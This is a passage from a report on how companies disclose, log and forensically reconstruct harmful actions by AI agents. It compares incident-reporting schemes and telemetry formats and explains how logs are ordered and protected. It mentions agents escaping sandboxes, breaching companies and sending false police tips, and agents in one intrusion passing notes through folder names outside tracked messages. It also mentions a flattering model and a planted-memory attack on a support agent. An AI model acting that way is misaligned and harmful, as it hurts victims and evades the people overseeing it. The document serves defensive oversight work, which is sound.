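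Manifold's count is more useful for studying disclosure because the company also examined what each report revealed. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the company compiled a ledger of publicly reported incidents, from sandbox escapes to software supply chain compromises, in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. This criterion avoids the difficulty with the October definition, since an operator doesn't intend a harmful action whether or not an outsider prompted it. However, it would leave out near-misses.

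Manifold then recorded how much each disclosure revealed, with these results:

| Measure | Result | Approximate number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause fully disclosed | 24% | 14 of 59 |
| Exact model and version disclosed | 12% | 7 of 59 |
| "Core details" not entirely revealed | 92% | Not a count of incidents |
| Median time from the first action to disclosure | 70 days | Not applicable |

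The 92% figure appears to combine all the "core details" across all 59 incidents. These details are facts about the agent's setup, such as the model and version, the standing instructions and the reasoning settings. If there were ten of them, for example, 59 incidents would give 590 entries, and about 543 would be incomplete. A partial answer, such as naming the model but not the version, also counts as "not entirely revealed", so the figure does not mean that 92% of companies revealed nothing.

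These results depend heavily on how strictly Manifold judged whether a detail was complete. IT Brew doesn't report Manifold's rules or whether a second person checked its judgements. Manifold also has an interest in the conclusion, since poor disclosure is a reason to buy its products. The figure for the exact model and version is probably the most reliable, because a reader can check whether a disclosure includes them, while whether a company has "fully" explained a root cause is a matter of opinion.

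A company may leave out the root cause because it doesn't know it. OpenAI, for example, could not fully explain what had made GPT-4o so flattering. A company may also publish a short disclosure before finishing its investigation. Neither reason explains omitting the model and version, which the operator can usually look up, so the 12% figure is better evidence that companies choose to leave information out.

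The omission matters to other users of the same model. If the company in the support-agent example reads that another firm's agent leaked a file, it needs to know the model and version to judge whether its own agent is at risk. Without seeing the standing instructions, it can't tell whether the other firm had explicitly allowed exports. Manifold's Bastien Eymery compared the disclosures to an iceberg, with only a small part of each story visible.

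The ledger contains only incidents that became public, so it measures how much companies reveal once an incident is known, not how often they disclose incidents at all. The 24% and 12% would probably be lower if Manifold could count every incident, including those companies keep secret.

### How long disclosure takes

The 70-day median has a related weakness, because it leaves out incidents that had not yet been disclosed. The ledger listed 59 incidents on 30 October, so it could include an incident that began on 15 September only if someone had disclosed it within 45 days. This makes the median shorter than it would be if Manifold waited for later disclosures, although the effect may be small if most of the incidents began in earlier months.

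Manifold counts from the agent's first action, so the 70 days include any time before anyone noticed the incident. A company that takes 65 days to discover an incident and five to publish it has the same total as one that discovers it immediately and publishes ten weeks later. The total therefore doesn't distinguish a company that needs better monitoring from one that may need a publication deadline.

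Victims may hear privately before the public does, but that can take just as long. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to a government agency, Services Australia, which was not running the agent. An affected organisation can therefore wait longer for a private warning than the typical incident in the ledger took to become public, which Manifold puts at 70 days. Because the two figures measure different delays, they don't show that OpenAI was two weeks slower than usual.

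TechRadar reports two other long delays. Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Hugging Face published its first disclosure of the July intrusion much sooner, seven days after the agents' first recorded action, and OpenAI contacted it about the matching credentials four days later. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, so it did not have to wait for a warning.

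These delays limit what an investigator can recover. The TechRadar article gives 90 days as the typical retention period for audit logs, so an Australian investigator would have had six days to save the earliest records. After four months, those records would be gone. A provider that kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days would have deleted the relevant ones well before 70 or 84 days had passed, unless it had already suspended deletion.

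Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was too long, but accepted that the right delay depends on the type of incident and how long the weakness takes to fix. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, said it may be necessary to contact a product's users before telling the public. He suggested CVE, the existing system for publishing software vulnerabilities, as an imperfect model.

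A deadline can also be too short. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an association of AI developers, recommends against timelines that do not allow thorough analysis. The Forum's members would have to meet those deadlines and so have an interest in longer ones, but an early report that gets the cause wrong could mislead its readers. The EU addresses most of this concern by allowing the first report to be incomplete. A private warning to victims needs even less analysis, because a developer can warn a system's owner even if it doesn't yet know why its agent entered the system.

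Disclosures would be more useful if each gave four dates: when the agent first acted, when someone noticed, when the victims received notice and when the account became public. Readers could then see how long detection, notification and publication each took.

### What a fuller report would contain

*Beyond Predictable Paths*, published in September 2026, proposes what companies should record about security incidents involving agents. Anastasia Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse, who co-wrote it, combined contributions from 23 experts in universities, companies and standards work. They argue that a report should describe the agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of reasoning, tool calls, memory use and outside interactions that led to the incident. An agent can do something harmful at step 40 because of text it read at step 3, whereas an incident with a simpler AI system may depend on a single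 input and output.

Their preliminary scheme has 17 elements. Three subjects appear in it twice, once for what the design allowed and once for what actually happened. The second column matters because an agent makes many of its choices while it is running, and its operators may change how closely they supervise it. In the support-agent case, the pairs might look like this:

| Subject | What the design allowed | What happened during the incident |
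|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Staff must approve every export | A manager had switched off approvals for the week |
| Tools | The agent can search, export files and send email | It called the export tool with one file number and received a download link |
| Architecture | A filter checks each ticket before the main agent reads it | The filter timed out, and the harness passed on the ticket unchecked |

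A report based only on the agent's design would describe it as well controlled. A report based only on the events would show that nobody approved the export, but not that somebody should have. Pustozerova and colleagues call the two kinds of autonomy "theoretical" and "effective". They compare an agent whose user approves its code before release with one whose user has allowed it to run code continuously without asking. If the first agent exposes private data, the report should record that a human approved the code. Pustozerova and colleagues also admit that researchers have not yet worked out how to document autonomy, which is a matter of degree and can differ from one tool to the next.

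The other elements trace where an instruction came from and what it affected. They include messages between the agent and the user, the agent's reasoning, the origin of outside data, and everything the agent read or wrote. They also include the identity and authentication tokens the agent used, its actions on the operating system, the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, and the full chain of delegation. Recording that chain would prevent readers of OpenClaw's transcripts from mistaking the main agent's instructions, which are labeled "user", for the user's own. For systems with several agents, the scheme adds the messages between them and the protocols that coordinate them, because the combination may fail even when each part works correctly.

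Ezell and colleagues had already recommended that companies keep the agent's inputs, outputs and tool requests. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds more records relevant to attacks, especially memory reads and writes. Suppose a ticket in March tricks the support agent into saving a note that exports to a certain address are approved, and the agent acts on the note in October. The agent's context in October would show the note, but only a record of the March write would show who had put it there. The EU requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which could pass before anyone noticed such a slow attack.

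Even a detailed record can be hard to use if it captures the wrong kind of event. For example, an agent that operates a web browser may log only where on the screen it clicked, while an investigator needs to know that one of those clicks pressed the "approve" button. Pustozerova and colleagues call this a semantic gap and list closing it as an unsolved problem.

The proposal synthesizes expert opinion. Pustozerova and colleagues did not test whether an investigator with all 17 elements could explain more incidents than one with fewer, and they have not decided which elements should be mandatory. They note that contributors don't necessarily endorse every part. The scheme covers attacks on agents, but they suggest its description of the agent could also help with incidents like the July intrusion, in which the agents were the source.

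Putting everything on the list into a public report would also be unwise. For example, an authentication token that still works would let a reader into the system. The report could identify the account behind the token without reproducing the token. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence a company should log from the information it should disclose, but they don't say where to draw the line. Their scheme is currently better suited to deciding what to preserve than to designing a form for publication.

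Incident reports may themselves attract attacks. An outsider who knows what a company must report could design an attack that leaves no trace in the required fields. A competitor could provoke an incident in the hope that the report would reveal trade secrets. If the company uses an agent to write its reports, an attacker might manipulate that agent. Pustozerova and colleagues raise these possibilities for researchers to examine, but give no example involving an actual agent incident report.

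### Who should file reports, and how openly

Work at Carnegie Mellon University focuses more on how organisations collect reports than on which fields the reports contain. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a presentation at NIST's May workshop, Turri (2026) gave three reasons why AI incidents are hard to document. Failures depend on where and how people use the system. They can begin at many points in the system's life, such as when a developer retrains the model or updates its data. Their underlying causes are also difficult to infer from observable behaviour.

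*Beyond Predictable Paths* answers the first two difficulties with more detailed evidence about the agent and its surroundings. However, its 17 elements mostly describe what the agent could do and what it did, and include little about earlier training or updates to the model. Turri's timeline is wider, modeled on aviation reports that cover a flight from loading to disembarkation. Neither approach solves the third difficulty, because even a complete trajectory can leave the reason for a choice uncertain.

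Turri also suggests keeping a database of AI systems before any incident occurs and linking reports to it. Some governments already publish registers listing each system's purpose, inputs and outputs, techniques and responsible parties. These entries are far too general to reconstruct an incident from, but a more detailed, private register could hold the design half of Pustozerova and colleagues' pairs, including the agent's permitted tools, intended autonomy and planned architecture. After an incident, the company would only have to add what happened. It would need to update the register whenever it changed the agent, or its report would compare the incident with an outdated design.

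*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) finds that existing incident databases lack both detail and a standard structure, and proposes a common set of fields that includes the severity of each incident. Turri suggests a mandatory repository, under federal oversight, of first-hand reports that officials could validate and investigate. She also proposes an anonymous channel so that engineers and whistleblowers can describe failures without fear of reprisal.

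A report that includes an agent's full trajectory is hard to keep anonymous, because the agent's instructions, tools and message history would probably identify the company and perhaps the engineer who reported the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standardised reports should avoid narrative and use broad categories that each cover many incidents. This protects the reporter, but it could remove the detail that explains what went wrong, such as a file number or an odd phrase.

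Aviation shows that a duty to report doesn't have to deter people from reporting. EU rules for civil aviation combine mandatory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and, in most cases, protect people who report from punishment, as Pustozerova and colleagues note. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum says that voluntary information sharing should not accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. If sharing a near-miss with other developers starts an official investigation, a company may not share the next one.

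The Eurasia Review article proposes a much shorter report for near-misses, covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained the incident, and the effects. An engineer could complete the report in an afternoon and leave out the company's name. It would let another company check whether its own agents had crossed the same boundary, but it would not be enough to reconstruct what an agent did.

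## The competing formats for recording what an agent did

Companies that recorded all 17 elements in *Beyond Predictable Paths* would still need a common format to combine their records with anyone else's. The three main candidates are OpenTelemetry's conventions, developed by engineers who monitor running software; the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), used by security teams that look for attacks; and the Agent Audit Trail, one author's proposal for showing auditors what an agent did.

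### What a format fixes and what it leaves open

Most basically, a format sets the name of each item in a record. Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions* gives the example of three teams that store the same text as "prompt", "input.text" and "messages[0].content". Any tool that reads all three teams' records has to keep a table of equivalent names. A format also specifies the fields every record must have, how to build the identifiers that link records, and the types of action a record can describe. With a fixed list of action types, an investigator can search for every tool call without guessing what each developer called it.

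Some things are hard to fix. Tool arguments have a different structure for every tool, as Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) points out, so a format can reserve a place for them but can't say in advance what they will contain. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way of connecting agents to tools.)

Whoever implements the format decides the rest, including which optional fields to fill, how long to keep the records and who may read them. Even a required field may be empty. Documentation from Tenzir, a company whose software processes security data, lists a field for threat intelligence from public sources as required in one kind of OCSF event. Sample records in *AOS tracing with OCSF*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, have an empty list in that field.

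### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes the telemetry engineers use to find faults and measure performance. Its basic record, the span, describes one operation and gives its start and end times. Spans from the same job share a trace identifier, and each span except the first points to the one that started it. An AI support agent's work on a ticket might produce one span for the whole job and one for each model or tool call.

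OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for generative AI, including the standing instructions, the chat history in the order the model received it, retrieved documents, the randomness setting, and the name, arguments and result of each tool call. A trace with all of these switched on would hold most of the context, which the researchers who examined OpenClaw's disk could only approximate.

Most of the fields are optional, however. For an ordinary model call, the only fields required in every span are the operation type and the provider's name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* marks the chat history as "Opt-In", so software leaves it out unless the operator asks for it. The name of the model that responded is only "Recommended". OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal information, and lets software filter or shorten them. A valid record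 of the support agent's model call could therefore stop just before the planted text, and no field marks that something is missing.

The list has a field for the number of tokens a model used for reasoning, but none for the reasoning text, which has to go inside the output messages. Those are also opt-in, so a trace with the default settings might show that the model used 900 tokens for reasoning before it exported the file, but not what the reasoning was.

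The response identifier, a recommended field, could solve part of the matching problem in the support-agent case. The provider assigns one to each response, and if the company's software saves it in the span, the company can ask the provider for that exact response instead of searching by time. The storage service would still have only the account name and file, unless it had also received and saved the trace identifier.

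OpenTelemetry's conventions have changed a lot, which makes older records harder to search. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still had the status "Development" in April 2026. The project has withdrawn its original fields for prompts and completions and replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". It also changed the standard value for the company xAI from "xai" to "x_ai". Someone searching two years of logs for xAI's models would need to know both fields and both spellings.

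During 2026 OpenTelemetry moved these conventions out of its main specification and into their own repository, which had 123 open issues in May. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, described the new schema as unreleased and warned that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means.

### OCSF

OCSF gives security products a common way to describe events, so that an analyst can search records from a firewall, a cloud service and a laptop together. It sorts events into numbered classes, such as 6003 for API activity, which covers requests from one program to another to create, read, update or delete something. Tenzir lists the request's details and source among the required fields for this class, but the destination is only recommended. An investigator looking into an export to an outsider would probably want the destination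 most.

Version 1.8.0 of OCSF, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, a set of extra fields that software can attach to existing classes. According to the *Class* page for this profile in lmodel's restatement of OCSF in another modelling language, the profile adds a recommended description of the model and an optional "message context" covering protocols, roles, clients and sessions. Software can attach both to events about API requests, databases and running processes.

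OWASP had already mapped agents to OCSF as part of its Agent Observability Standard. In its sample records, the agent appears as the user, with the type "AI Agent", and the tool appears as the service that received the request. The tool's arguments, the session, the model and the reasoning mostly go into "unmapped", which OCSF reserves for data outside its schema. The reasoning is a single line, "User requested customer information", which is closer to a summary than a reasoning trace. The samples are marked as OCSF version 1.0.0, so software using a newer version could at least move the model into the AI profile.

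OCSF's vocabulary can also confuse people looking for AI agents. lmodel shows that an "agent" in OCSF is a sensor, such as the monitoring software on an employee's laptop. The person or program behind an event is its "actor", and lmodel lists six ways to identify one, including a user, a process, a session and an application's name. Software has to supply only one of them, so an event could satisfy the rule by identifying only the support agent's session, even if an employee had started it and given the agent its permissions.

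OCSF has wide support in the security industry. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* says vendors are backing it. OCSF has been a Linux Foundation project since November 2024 and has had more than 1,280 contributors from 200 organisations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. Rod Wallace, who wrote that article, led OCSF's founding at AWS.

His article is less reliable on OCSF's international status. He expected the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, to ratify OCSF as a standard by June 2026. But on 10 June the ITU's entry for the project, *Vendor agnostic security data schemas for integrated cyber defence solutions* (2019), still listed it as under study, at low priority, with a target of September 2027.

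In August, ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026) proposed a tenth revision that would align the text with OCSF 1.9.0 and repair its catalogue of event classes. The day before, the ITU had received an objection from the Russian Federation, *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas* (2026). Companies can use OCSF without the ITU's approval, but governments that prefer formal international standards may wait for it.

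### The Agent Audit Trail

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format designed for AI agents from the start. Sharif submitted version 01 on 19 August 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

An Internet-Draft is not an adopted standard. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless the author replaces it or the IETF takes it further. Drafts that become standards are usually first adopted by a working group, and their file names then begin with "draft-ietf". This draft's file name begins with "draft-sharif" and the draft names no working group, so there is no sign that one had adopted it by that date. The heading "Standards Track" gives the status Sharif hopes the draft will reach. Version 01 expires on 19 February 2027.

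Every record must have 12 fields:

- **Identity:** the agent, its software version, the session and a "trust level" for how well others have verified the agent's identity.
- **Action:** the type of action, its details, the outcome and the time.
- **Position:** the record's own identifier, the identifier of the previous record, a fingerprint of that record, and whether the software wrote this record before, during or after the action.

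The seven types of action are tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, escalations, errors and lifecycle events such as the start of a session. An outcome can be a success, failure, timeout, denial or escalation.

Recording when the software wrote each entry is a useful addition, because a log written after an export can't prove a company's claim that it checks every export against a policy first. For systems that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk, Sharif requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, and expects another afterwards. The support agent probably isn't high-risk, so a single record after the export would comply.

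The biggest difference from OpenTelemetry is that an Agent Audit Trail must not contain raw inputs or outputs. It stores hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the text. The record of a tool call must include a hash of its arguments, but the model's name and hashes of the input and reasoning are optional. A company that wants to keep the original text must store it in a separate system and link it by record number.

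Recording a hash instead of the arguments themselves protects privacy and saves space. Sharif estimates that a year of records from an agent producing 10,000 a day would take up only 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes. But hashing also removes what an investigator most needs to read. If the company still has the original arguments, the hash can confirm that nobody has altered them. If it doesn't, the investigator can only guess the arguments, hash each guess and look for a match. The guess has to be exact, down to the order and spacing of the fields, and Sharif doesn't prescribe a standard layout for the arguments before hashing.

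It is hard to tell from a hash whether it was computed from the right data, as the draft's own sample records show. The hash for the agent's reasoning in a £500 payment begins with the same 16 characters as the hash of the single digit "1". The hash for the arguments of a sanctions check begins like the hash of empty text. These are presumably placeholders, but software that checks only a record's structure would accept the same values in a real log. Checking software should still reject the samples, because their session identifier breaks the draft's rule for forming one.

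The draft is also unreliable on the AI Act. It says the logging duty starts in August 2026, but the EU had postponed it in July. Its compliance checklist treats details that the Act requires only for remote biometric identification as requirements for all high-risk systems.

Sharif thanks independent developers who built working software from the previous version, but doesn't name them. He works for a security company, CyberSecAI, and takes the trust levels from another of his own drafts. Companies that adopted the audit trail would therefore have a reason to look at that draft too.

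### The support agent's export in two formats

Suppose the support agent's export took place on 5 October 2026 and concerned file 48213. An abridged OpenTelemetry span for the tool call might look like this:

```
{
  "trace_id": "7c1e",
  "parent_span_id": "a4",
  "start_time": "2026-10-05T10:00:04Z",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "export_file",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_52",
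  "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
    "file": "48213",
    "send_to": "storage.example"
  }
}
```

The company's security team wants the same event in OCSF. Following OWASP's approach, a converter might produce this:

```
{
  "class_uid": 6003,
  "activity_id": 2,
  "time": 1791194404000,
  "metadata": { "correlation_uid": "7c1e" },
  "actor": {
    "user": { "name": "support-agent", "type": "AI Agent" }
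  },
  "api": { "operation": "export_file" },
  "src_endpoint": { "hostname": "support.internal" },
  "unmapped": {
    "arguments": { "file": "48213", "send_to": "storage.example" }
  }
}
```

The conversion preserves the time exactly, because OCSF's long number is the same moment in milliseconds since the start of 1970. It also preserves the tool's name and the trace identifier. The file number remains only because the converter kept the arguments under "unmapped". A detection rule written for standard OCSF fields wouldn't cover that field, and another company's converter might use a different label or drop the arguments. This converter dropped the tool call's own identifier, which the investigator would need if the agent had exported several files in the same trace.

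OCSF requires a number for the kind of activity, so the converter also had to judge which one fit an export. Reading, which is number 2, seems closest. OWASP's sample labels a read-only database query as number 1, which OCSF uses for creating something. An analyst searching for agents that read customer data could miss every event labelled that way.

The most serious losses come from converting one span at a time. In OpenTelemetry, the planted text and the model's name belong to the span for the earlier model call, and the OCSF event has only the trace identifier to link it to that span. If the company keeps security events for a year and traces for 30 days, the span will be deleted long before the event that refers to it. Even a converter that fetches the model's name can pick the wrong one. A company may request "gpt-4" and receive a response from "gpt-4-0613", and OpenTelemetry has a field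 for each name, but only the second identifies the version that ran.

Neither record shows who gave the agent authority to export files. The OCSF record could mislead analysts about this, because the agent's name appears where they would expect a person's.

| Fact about the export | OpenTelemetry trace | OCSF event for the tool call | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Yes | Yes | Yes, and whether the record came before or after the action |
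| Which tool the agent used | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which file it exported | If the operator records arguments | Under "unmapped", if the converter keeps it | As part of a hash |
| What the agent had read | In the model-call span, if the operator records messages | No | As an optional hash |
| Which model version ran | In the model-call span; recommended | In the AI profile, if the software fills it | Optional |
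| Who delegated the authority | No field for it | Not required | Only when one agent delegates to another |

### Evidence packages from forensic tools

The three main formats are for software that records events as they happen. Some developers have instead built tools that gather whatever an agent left behind and bundle it for investigators. One such tool, AgentDFIR, is free and open-source, and can read files from 12 agent products, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. The published list of OpenClaw's traces covers only that product.

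AgentDFIR's package contains exact copies of the original files, a list describing each one, and separate logs of the collection and the chain of custody. It also records who ran the case and the machine's clock and time zone settings. AgentDFIR keeps the original files apart from the timeline and findings, which an investigator can therefore delete and produce again with better software.

The tool also labels how well the evidence supports each action. "Requested" means a person asked for the action, "reported" means the model's output states that it happened, and "observed" means the transcript contains a tool call. An action becomes "corroborated" only when independent evidence from the machine or network confirms it, and "contradicted" when such evidence shows it didn't happen. Otherwise it stays "unknown". The support agent's export would be observed at first and corroborated once the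 investigator had matched it to the storage service's access log. None of the three main formats requires this distinction, which would have been useful to Wijk and colleagues because their transcripts included false tool calls.

There is little evidence that anyone uses the package format. AgentDFIR's GitHub page had six stars on 2 September 2026. Stars are a crude measure of interest, and investigators may prefer not to advertise their tools, but a widely used tool would normally have many more. AgentDFIR can also export its results to OpenTelemetry and OCSF 1.3, but that version of OCSF came before the AI profile, so events exported to it can't use the profile's fields for the model.

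Another tool, AgentTrace, has its own signed bundles and event format, the "Unified Forensic Event", into which it converts records from seven kinds of source. Its developers have tested it only on synthetic data and have published one release, version 0.1.0. They distribute it under the package name "agentdfir", so a Python user who tries to install the other tool by that name will get AgentTrace instead. OpenTelemetry leaves the text of an agent's messages out of its records by default, so AgentTrace's documentation is too optimistic in describing recording as "largely solved".

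| | OpenTelemetry | OCSF | Agent Audit Trail | AgentDFIR package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Finding faults | Detecting attacks | Showing compliance | Preserving evidence after an incident |
| What must be present | For a model call, the operation and provider | Depends on the event class; for API activity, includes the request and its source | 12 fields in every record | Original files, their descriptions and a custody log |
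| Prompts and tool arguments | Full text, if the operator opts in | Optional message context; OWASP puts arguments under "unmapped" | Hashes only | Whatever the agent saved |
| Reasoning traces | A token count; any text goes inside output messages | Under "unmapped" in OWASP's samples | Optional hash | Whatever the agent saved |
| Maintainer | OpenTelemetry project | OCSF project, at the Linux Foundation | One author | Open-source developers |
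| Status in late 2026 | In its own repository since the move | In wide use; ITU version under study in June | Individual draft, not an IETF standard | Working software with few visible users |

### Why there are so many

There may be so many formats because they serve different purposes, and the differences between the main three fit this explanation well. Engineers looking for a fault want timings, token counts and, when necessary, the full prompt. Security analysts want to compare an agent's request with millions of other events, so they need the same few fields in all of them. An auditor may only need to know that a check took place and that nobody has changed the record. A company can show both without handing over customers' messages.

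But this explanation can't account for rival formats with the same purpose. Arize's OpenInference describes model calls and agent steps for engineers, just as OpenTelemetry's own conventions do. Arthur, which also sells monitoring software, notes that both work within OpenTelemetry and that developers only have to choose which set of names to use. Similarly, AgentDFIR and AgentTrace are both for forensic investigators.

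Another explanation is that vendors gain from having their own formats, because a customer with years of records in one format will find it expensive to leave. The security company Palo Alto Networks (2026) provides some evidence for this. When its AI security product sends log entries to a customer's own monitoring system, each entry includes a link instead of the raw prompt, which the analyst can read only in Palo Alto Networks' console. The company says this reduces storage costs and avoids spreading personal information. Those are sensible reasons, but the customer's copy is still incomplete, and a customer that later changed supplier could be left with links that don't work. Microsoft also has a separate schema for agent events in its security product Sentinel, although a product that combines records from many sources needs some internal format.

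Other vendors, by contrast, support shared formats. UiPath's *Agents release notes* (2026) describe a preview feature that sends agents' traces, including prompts and tool calls, to any monitoring system that accepts OpenTelemetry. Arize accepts spans that use OpenTelemetry's names and converts them to its own names. Amazon sells services that work with OCSF, so it benefits when other companies produce data in that format. Vendors may want a common format for the records even while they compete on the tools that analyze them.

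Some duplication seems to come from developers who needed a field before they could find an agreed one. *Semantic Conventions*, from TruLens, a tool that evaluates AI applications, adds fields for MCP because "No OTEL MCP convention currently exists". OpenTelemetry's new repository listed MCP conventions in May 2026. The TruLens page may be out of date, but anyone who has built software on the extra fields now has a reason to keep them. Commercial advantage is also unlikely to explain the two forensic tools, which are free.

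Differences in purpose therefore explain the three main formats better than vendors' interests do. Vendors' interests have more influence on where the full text of a prompt is stored, which no format controls.

### Extending a format or writing a new one

The practical argument for extending an existing format is that companies already have software that reads it. A security team that receives OCSF events can immediately search an agent's actions alongside firewall logs. *AI Security Events* (2025), another Internet-Draft, adds five categories of event, including data access and policy enforcement, to OCSF and two older security formats, and explicitly does not try to replace those formats. AWS reports that the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together, which could eventually remove some of the translation problems in the support-agent example.

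The argument for a new format is that the old ones describe separate events, while an investigation of an agent depends on the connections between them. Another draft submitted to the IETF says that existing audit records don't consistently show who delegated a task, what the user intended or how the agent's authorization changed. It proposes an architecture that would link these to what the agent did. Adding fields to OCSF may not achieve this if developers leave them optional or put them under "unmapped". A new format can also set rules that a list of fields doesn't cover, such as Sharif's requirement that some records be made before the action takes place.

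Extending OpenTelemetry or OCSF still looks better than adopting a new format, because most of what is missing could be added as fields, and rules about when to write a record could apply to any format. Advocates of a new format would also have to persuade companies to replace or duplicate their existing logging, and the Agent Audit Trail's records would be less useful to investigators unless companies also kept the original text. The main weakness of extending OpenTelemetry or OCSF is that so much in them is optional. A forensic profile could correct that for agents with access to money or customer data. For the support agent, it would need to make four of OpenTelemetry's existing fields compulsory: the input messages, the tool arguments, the name of the model that responded and the provider's response identifier. It would also need a new field for the person or system that authorized the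 task.

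## How logs are put in order and protected from change

Even if companies made all those fields compulsory, an investigator would still have to put the records in order and show that nobody had changed them. Engineers partly solved both problems long before AI agents existed, but the usual solutions have limits that matter when an agent or its operator controls the log.

### When the clocks disagree

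Suppose the storage service's clock in the support-agent case runs two seconds slow. The service sends the file at 10:00:05 but logs the download as 10:00:03, a second before the tool call that caused it. An investigator who merged the logs by time would see the download listed before the tool call, and could wrongly conclude that somebody else had used the agent's account.

Shared identifiers prevent this mistake. If the harness sends a request number with the export and the storage service records the number, the investigator can match the two entries. A parent link, like the one in an OpenTelemetry span, then shows their order.

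| Event | Logged time | Identifier | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens the ticket | 10:00:00 | r-50 | None |
| Agent calls the export tool | 10:00:04 | r-51 | r-50 |
| Storage service sends the file | 10:00:03 | r-52 | r-51 |

The service could not respond to a request it hadn't received, so r-52 came after r-51 whatever the clocks show. The link also lets the investigator estimate the clock error. If the harness received the result at 10:00:06 by its own clock, the service must have sent the file between 10:00:04 and 10:00:06. The service logged this at 10:00:03, so its clock was one to three seconds behind the company's. The investigator can apply this correction to the service's other entries from around the same time.

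Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft tells companies to synchronize their clocks and raise an alert if one drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. It also forbids any record in a session from having an earlier timestamp than the record before it. This rule would catch some forgeries, but it could also flag genuine records if the harness's clock had been running fast and was then set back.

Records that have neither usable timestamps nor links to each other may be impossible to order. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) describes software that reconstructs agents' decisions. The software labels such records "unorderable" and assigns lower confidence to the result.

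### Events with no fixed order

In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined "happened before" without using clocks. One event happened before another if any of these is true:

- Both took place in the same process, and that process did the first one earlier.
- The first was the sending of a message, and the second was its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

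Two events are concurrent if no chain connects them in either direction. Agents that work in parallel produce many concurrent events, so their records have only a partial order.

Suppose the support agent gives work to two helpers. One searches the customer's history and finds a warning not to release any files, while the other exports the file. Both events happened after the main agent's instructions, but neither could have affected the other unless the helpers communicated. Even with perfect clocks, an earlier timestamp on the search wouldn't show that the exporting helper knew about the warning.

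Investigators can use vector clocks to put events from different agents' logs in order. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the system. According to *The Computer System Trail*, a 2026 text, an agent adds one to its own counter at each event and sends the whole list with every message. When it receives a message, it adds one to its own counter and, for each of the others, keeps the higher of the value it already has and the value it received.

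With the counters in the order main agent, search helper, export helper, the case looks like this:

| Event | Counters |
|---|---|
| Main agent instructs the search helper | (1, 0, 0) |
| Main agent instructs the export helper | (2, 0, 0) |
| Search helper receives its instruction | (1, 1, 0) |
| Search helper finds the warning | (1, 2, 0) |
| Export helper receives its instruction | (2, 0, 1) |
| Export helper exports the file | (2, 0, 2) |

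One event happened before another only if none of its counters is higher than the other event's. The warning's second counter is higher than the export's, but its first and third are lower, so the two events are concurrent. If the search helper had passed on the warning before the export, the export's counters would have been (2, 3, 3). None of the warning's counters is higher, so the investigator would know that the warning had reached the export helper in time.

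*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) applies the same method to groups of language-model agents by attaching a vector clock to every message. The Agent Audit Trail, which has no field for a vector clock, instead puts each parallel path in its own session and links the sessions through the delegation record.

Recording parallel events in a single file can make their order look more certain than it is. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of agents, treats the recorded order as only one of the sequences that the links between events allow. Vector clocks can also miss links, because they track only messages that carry their counters. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion exchanged notes through folder names, so counters on their official messages would have made some connected events look concurrent.

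### What a trusted timestamp adds

A company could set its own clock back and write a record that looks a week old. A trusted timestamp makes this harder. The company sends the record's hash, but not the record itself, to an outside timestamping authority. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result.

Sharif recommends these timestamps for agents with strongly verified identities and describes them as proof of when somebody created a record. They prove only that the record existed by a certain time. The record could be older, and its contents could be false. For example, a company could invent an entry at 10:00:06 and get a genuine timestamp for it at 10:00:07.

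Sharif estimates that each timestamp request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so he advises sending records in batches. A timestamp every minute wouldn't help show which came first, a ticket or an export, if they were four seconds apart, but it would be enough to disprove an accusation that the company had written the whole log after the customer complained.

### How a hash chain works

A hash chain protects the records from later changes. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint.

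Each record's hash is calculated from its own contents and the previous hash:

h(i) = SHA-256(record i, h(i−1))

The first record uses an agreed starting value for h(0). The table shows a chain of three records before and after somebody changes the file number in the second. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Original contents | Stored hash | Contents after the change | Recalculated hash |
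|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opened the ticket | 3f9a | Same | 3f9a |
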